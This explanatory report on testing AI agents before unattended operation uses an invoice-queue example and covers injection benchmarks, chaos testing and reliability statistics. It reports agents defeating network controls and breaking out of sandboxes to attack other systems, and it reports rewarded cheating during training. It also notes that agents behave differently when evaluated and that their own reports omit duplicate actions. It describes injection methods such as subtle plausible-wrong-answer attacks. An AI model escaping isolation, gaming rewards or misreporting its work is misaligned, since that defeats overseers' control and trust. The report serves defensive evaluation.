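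Training probably contributed to the misbehaviour. At OpenAI, cheating increased during the training runs that led to the research model, and some of it earned rewards. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model without this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

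The evidence supports both explanations, weak isolation and poor model alignment, to different degrees in each incident. Better isolation alone would probably have prevented Anthropic's incident. Weak isolation explains less of the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI did have network controls and its agents worked to defeat them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) treats even AISI's case, where the internet was open by design, as evidence about the model's alignment. A company that buys its models can't retrain them, but it can choose a model with a better record and assume that any model will eventually find a gap in its isolation.

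It can also write prompts that remain valid when something is misconfigured. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. On the invoice ticket, a prompt might tell the worker that it is connected to a test database. If someone has connected it to the live one by mistake, the worker could use that claim to dismiss signs that the customers are real. An instruction never to change live billing data would still apply.

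## Testing a system before leaving it unattended

It is better to find a wrong database connection before the system's first unattended night, even though a well-written instruction may still restrain the worker. A reviewer can first check permissions and network rules, then interrupt and repeat tasks, then try known injection attacks, and finally let the system do real work with limited consequences. The order matters because a later test can do harm if an earlier control is missing. Anthropic's hacking exercises reached real companies because nobody had confirmed that the network was closed.

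### Checking permissions and network rules

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises organizations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. It recommends that both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them. Organizations should use AI attackers only where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm a critical system.

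For the invoice ticket, a tester could work inside the worker's sandbox with the worker's credentials. The tester would try to read the payroll table, merge a change without approval, alter the audit log and reach a company-owned server that isn't on the allowlist. Each attempt should fail and leave a record. Testing from an engineer's laptop would prove little, because the laptop may have different access.

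Muruaga tested the Principal Chain's gateway with 99 scenarios in which two to eight parties pass a task along. The gateway decided all of them correctly, refusing 76 and allowing 23. The permitted cases are necessary because a gateway that refused everything would pass a test made up only of forbidden calls. Muruaga also reused an approval with different arguments, presented an expired one, and requested actions while the audit store was down. The gateway refused each time.

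A system whose runs can last twenty hours should have a separate test for expired authorization. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) gave a small agent runtime 100 actions with invalid or outdated authorization. A version that continued when the authorization check failed performed all 100, while a version that stopped performed none and was no slower.

### Interrupting and repeating tasks

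Chaos engineering means deliberately causing failures in a system to find out whether it recovers. Netflix popularized the practice, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies it to language-model agents. Australia's cyber security centre and its counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain also recommend it for agents in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026).

Xu's experiment shows what such a test should measure. The runtime could add an alert, update a ticket or change the status of a case. Xu crashed it before an action, after an action, and between an action and the record of its completion. Xu also delivered some requests twice. A separate record in the target system showed what had happened, so the results didn't depend on the runtime's log.

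| Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|
| None against repeated requests | Repeated the action in 117 of 200 tests |
| All: idempotency keys, a durable action log and a check of the target after a crash | Repeated none in 200 tests and recovered in 300 of 300 |
| All except the action log | Repeated none, but recovered in only 200 of 300 tests |
| All except the check after a crash | Repeated none, but couldn't establish the outcome in any of 100 crashes that followed an action |

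Without the check after a crash, the next invoice worker couldn't tell whether customer 212 had paid, and the ticket would wait for a person. A reviewer who counted only duplicate charges would still pass the last three setups.

The full setup handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. Xu used prerecorded model responses, so an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down much less. The full setup also doesn't mark an action complete without evidence. When Xu made the evidence log fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. A company has to decide whether it would rather leave work unresolved or finish work it can't later prove.

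These tests all ran on single machines against a simple database, with 24 constructed cases. A real payment service may behave differently, so the company would need to repeat the tests on its own system. If the company uses Symphony, it should also test what happens when Linear goes down and when a second orchestrator runs on the same project, since Symphony's specification handles both poorly.

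Larger models need these tests too. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) introduced wrong content, delays and malformed replies into tool calls, in proportions based on incidents from 1,774 MCP code repositories. Larger models did not tolerate the faults better than smaller ones.

### How the injection benchmarks work

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides four simulated environments for office work, Slack, travel and banking. Each contains data that the agent's tools can read and change, such as an inbox or a bank account. A user task might be to pay a bill, and an attacker's goal might be to send money to another account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment and puts the attacker's instructions in data that the agent needs to read.

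The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. The version that *SecOPD* (2026) uses has 949 pairs, and all the added pairs involve office work. After each run, ordinary code checks the result, such as whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

AgentDojo produces three scores:

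- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task despite the attack.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of pairs in which it achieves the attacker's goal.

Scores for task performance and resistance to attack need to be read together, because a weak agent may resist an attack only by failing to carry out the attacker's instructions. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack for this reason.

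InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB) are simpler:

| Benchmark | Contents | What counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 949 pairs in four environments, with tasks of many steps | The final state or the calls show that the attacker's goal was met |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 cases: 544 of data theft and 510 of direct harm | The agent makes the attacker's call after reading one hostile tool result |
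| ASB | 400 attack tools and 20 normal tools in ten scenarios | The agent uses the attack tool |

InjecAgent gives the model the hostile tool result directly, so it doesn't test how the agent plans or whether the agent would have found that result by itself.

Current models resist AgentDojo's standard attacks well. In tests by Ma and colleagues, fewer than 10% of these attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no added defense. Shi and colleagues report a much higher attack success rate for an unprotected agent on ASB, but they mostly tested an older model, so their result is weak evidence about current ones. Muruaga reports a 100% success rate against unprotected agents on both InjecAgent and ASB because the test assumes that the model obeys the attacker.

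### Benchmarks for several agents and longer tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested multi-CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo, a benchmark they published in October 2026. It has 949 attacks and divides AgentDojo's tools among two to four sub-agents under an orchestrator. They first checked that the division didn't make ordinary tasks much harder. None of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even with no added defense.

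*StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, another 2026 benchmark, as having longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. The agent has to change its plan as it goes, and some of the instructions it finds in outside material are helpful, so a defense can't succeed by making it ignore every instruction in a document. These tasks are closer to the work in a ticket queue, where a worker may have to follow a library's installation guide.

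Neither AgentDojo nor MultiAgentDojo tests anything close to a twenty-hour run. The longest tasks in the original AgentDojo needed 18 tool calls, and MultiAgentDojo divides up the same tasks. Jing and colleagues warn that many systems look safer in a single exchange than in a realistic session, where an attacker can steer the agent gradually.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates safety

Debenedetti and colleagues point out that it is very easy to build a defense that stops one particular attack. Ma and colleagues found that the PIGuard filter was also weak against adapted attacks in tests on the stronger DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The standard attack never succeeded there, but adapted attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time.

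A benchmark can also test the wrong attack goals. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected in *On Task, Off Track* that models reject attacks that obviously abandon the user's task but accept small harmful changes to a correct answer. On the invoice ticket, a worker might ignore an order to email the customer table to a stranger but put a false account number in an otherwise accurate message to finance.

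Gong and colleagues tested seven models and gave each attack method three tries per task. On language tasks such as answering questions, the success rate of attacks aimed at a plausible wrong answer was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher than that of standard attacks. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, standard attacks succeeded in 3.2% of cases and attacks aimed at a plausible wrong answer in 36.7%. Standard attacks were also the least successful kind against every model on agent tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

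Scoring can hide failures as well. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed five benchmarks and found that four relied mainly on strict pass-or-fail checks. These checks can miss an attack that succeeds in an unexpected form, and can give a good security score to a defense that leaves the agent useless.

A low attack success rate gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. In the Gray Swan IPI Arena, which Muruaga cites, attackers made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models and succeeded 0.5% to 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. If attempts were independent, an attacker facing the 0.5% rate would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 139 attempts. A queue that accepts tickets from the public may allow that many in a day.

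### Testing the model and the enforcement separately

Muruaga's method of inserting the attack call into a run tests only the enforcement. A reviewer also needs an ordinary injection test of the model, and good results on the two support different conclusions:

| | Test of the model | Test of the enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Put hostile text where the agent will read it | Submit the forbidden call as if the model had chosen it |
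| What a good result supports | This model, with this prompt, resists these attacks | The software blocks these calls whichever model makes them |
| What it leaves open | Other wording, other goals and later versions of the model | Harm through permitted calls, and forbidden outcomes that nobody listed |

*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) ran the same attacks with enforcement off and on, using 27 of AgentDojo's attack goals. With enforcement off, 50.7% of attacks succeeded on GPT-5.5 and 43.7% on a Claude Haiku model, compared with 2.5% on both with it on. The 50.7% doesn't contradict GPT-5.5's zero on MultiAgentDojo, because these attacks targeted the agent's planning phase, where it may be easier to mislead. But it does show that the zero is little guarantee against other kinds of attack.

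With enforcement enabled, adding a third model, Grok-4, raised the average to 15.4%, which the paper treats as an anomaly. A reviewer should investigate a difference like that before trusting the system, since enforcement outside the model ought to work about equally well for every model.

Testers also need the unprotected run to show that an attack works at all. In Muruaga's Slack tests, the attack that removes a user from the workspace failed even without the gateway, so its failure with the gateway is no evidence that the gateway helps.

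### Real work with limited consequences

ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so artificial tests can make them look better than they are. The agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in phases, evaluating it continuously, and withdrawing some of that freedom after failures. They also advise testing with and without other agents present.

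The invoice company could begin with real tickets but give workers a copy of the database, a test payment service and no outgoing email. Next, workers could propose changes to the real code while a person merges each one. The company would let workers finish some kinds of low-risk ticket overnight only after these two stages. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend drills. A drill could test whether the engineer on call answers an alert at 3:00 and can stop the queue.

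During the trial, somebody has to count failures from the services' own records, because the agents' reports leave out most duplicate actions.

### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose 300 trial runs finish without a failure. If the runs were independent and each had the same probability *p* of failing, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

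*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of runs. If the company's ten workers handle 200 tasks a day, the result is still compatible with

200 × 0.01 = 2 failures a day.

The true rate may be far lower, but the trial can't show that.

| Runs with no failure | 95% upper bound | Failures still possible at 200 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19 a day |
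| 100 | 3.0% | 6 a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 5 days |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every 500 days |

According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Princeton researchers argued to NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. The last two rows show those levels. Testing alone can't establish 99.999%, because collecting the required 300,000 runs would take more than four years at 200 tasks a day. To prevent the worst outcomes, such as emailing every customer, the company has to rely on controls that make the action impossible.

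Repeating the same tickets makes the bound too low. If the 300 runs were 20 tickets tried 15 times each, and each ticket gave the same result every time, the company would have only 20 independent results and a bound of about 14%. AgentDojo's 949 pairs have a similar weakness because they recombine 97 user tasks with a few dozen goals. The bound must also be higher if the company's checks miss failures. If they detect only half, 300 apparently clean runs give a bound of about 2%.

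The bound also applies only to the system and the mix of tasks in the trial. If a tenth of next month's tickets are of an untested kind, the trial gives no bound on their failure rate. Allowing for all of them to fail raises the overall bound to nearly 11%. A new model may make different mistakes, so the count has to start again. Wider permissions can make a harmless error serious. A worker that tried to delete a live table by mistake during the trial may have been blocked, but with the new permissions the same attempt would succeed.

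The calculation also doesn't account for attackers, because it assumes that future tasks will resemble the tested ones. An attacker looks for a kind of ticket that makes the system fail, then files it repeatedly.

### What published guidance asks for

None of the main guidance documents is binding, though a customer could require a company to follow one by contract.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks of unattended operation |
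|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 | Released in December 2025 | Attention to the most critical risks |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Published in May 2026 | Only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, with people approving decisions |
| *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* | Version 1.0, October 2026 | Strict technical limits, monitoring and a rapid way to stop agents |
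| NIST's report on adversarial machine learning | Draft, open for comment until December 18 | A shared vocabulary for attacks and defenses |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Design principles | No finished standard yet |

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, developed its list of ten risks for AI agents with more than 100 experts and practitioners. The list is meant for people who build, defend or make decisions about agents (OWASP, 2025). Muruaga, who contributes to OWASP, notes that it identifies threats but doesn't specify how to enforce limits while an agent runs. A company can use the list to look for gaps in a test plan, but covering all ten risks wouldn't show that the controls work.

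NIST's work on agents is less settled. In a January Federal Register notice, it asked for comments that may inform later guidelines. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that NIST began a wider standards program in February, alongside a concept paper on agent identity. By late October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) was still setting out design principles. On November 9, NIST (2026) released its draft on attacks against agents, intended to inform future standards and practice guides.

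The two documents from national agencies differ most on how much independence an agent should have. The May guidance recommends live monitoring, human approval at decision points, and agents that stop and escalate when uncertain. The October document is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. It relies more on single-use infrastructure, strict allowlists, a monitored gateway and automatic enforcement. It defines a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take, excluding actions caused by prompt injection, so a company still needs separate plans for dealing with attackers.

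Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the October document warns against relying only on other AI systems to monitor and restrain agents. A company that leaves an AI reviewer in sole charge overnight would go against this advice. The document also encourages companies to bring in outside auditors and to involve executives in decisions to pause or restart a project.

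The invoice worker as first described wouldn't meet the May guidance either. It reads customer records and changes billing code, which isn't low-risk, non-sensitive work. Also, when a run asks for help, Symphony retries it instead of escalating it. The company could come much closer by giving the worker invented customer data, allowing it only to propose a fix, and sending any ticket that needs a decision to a person in the morning.
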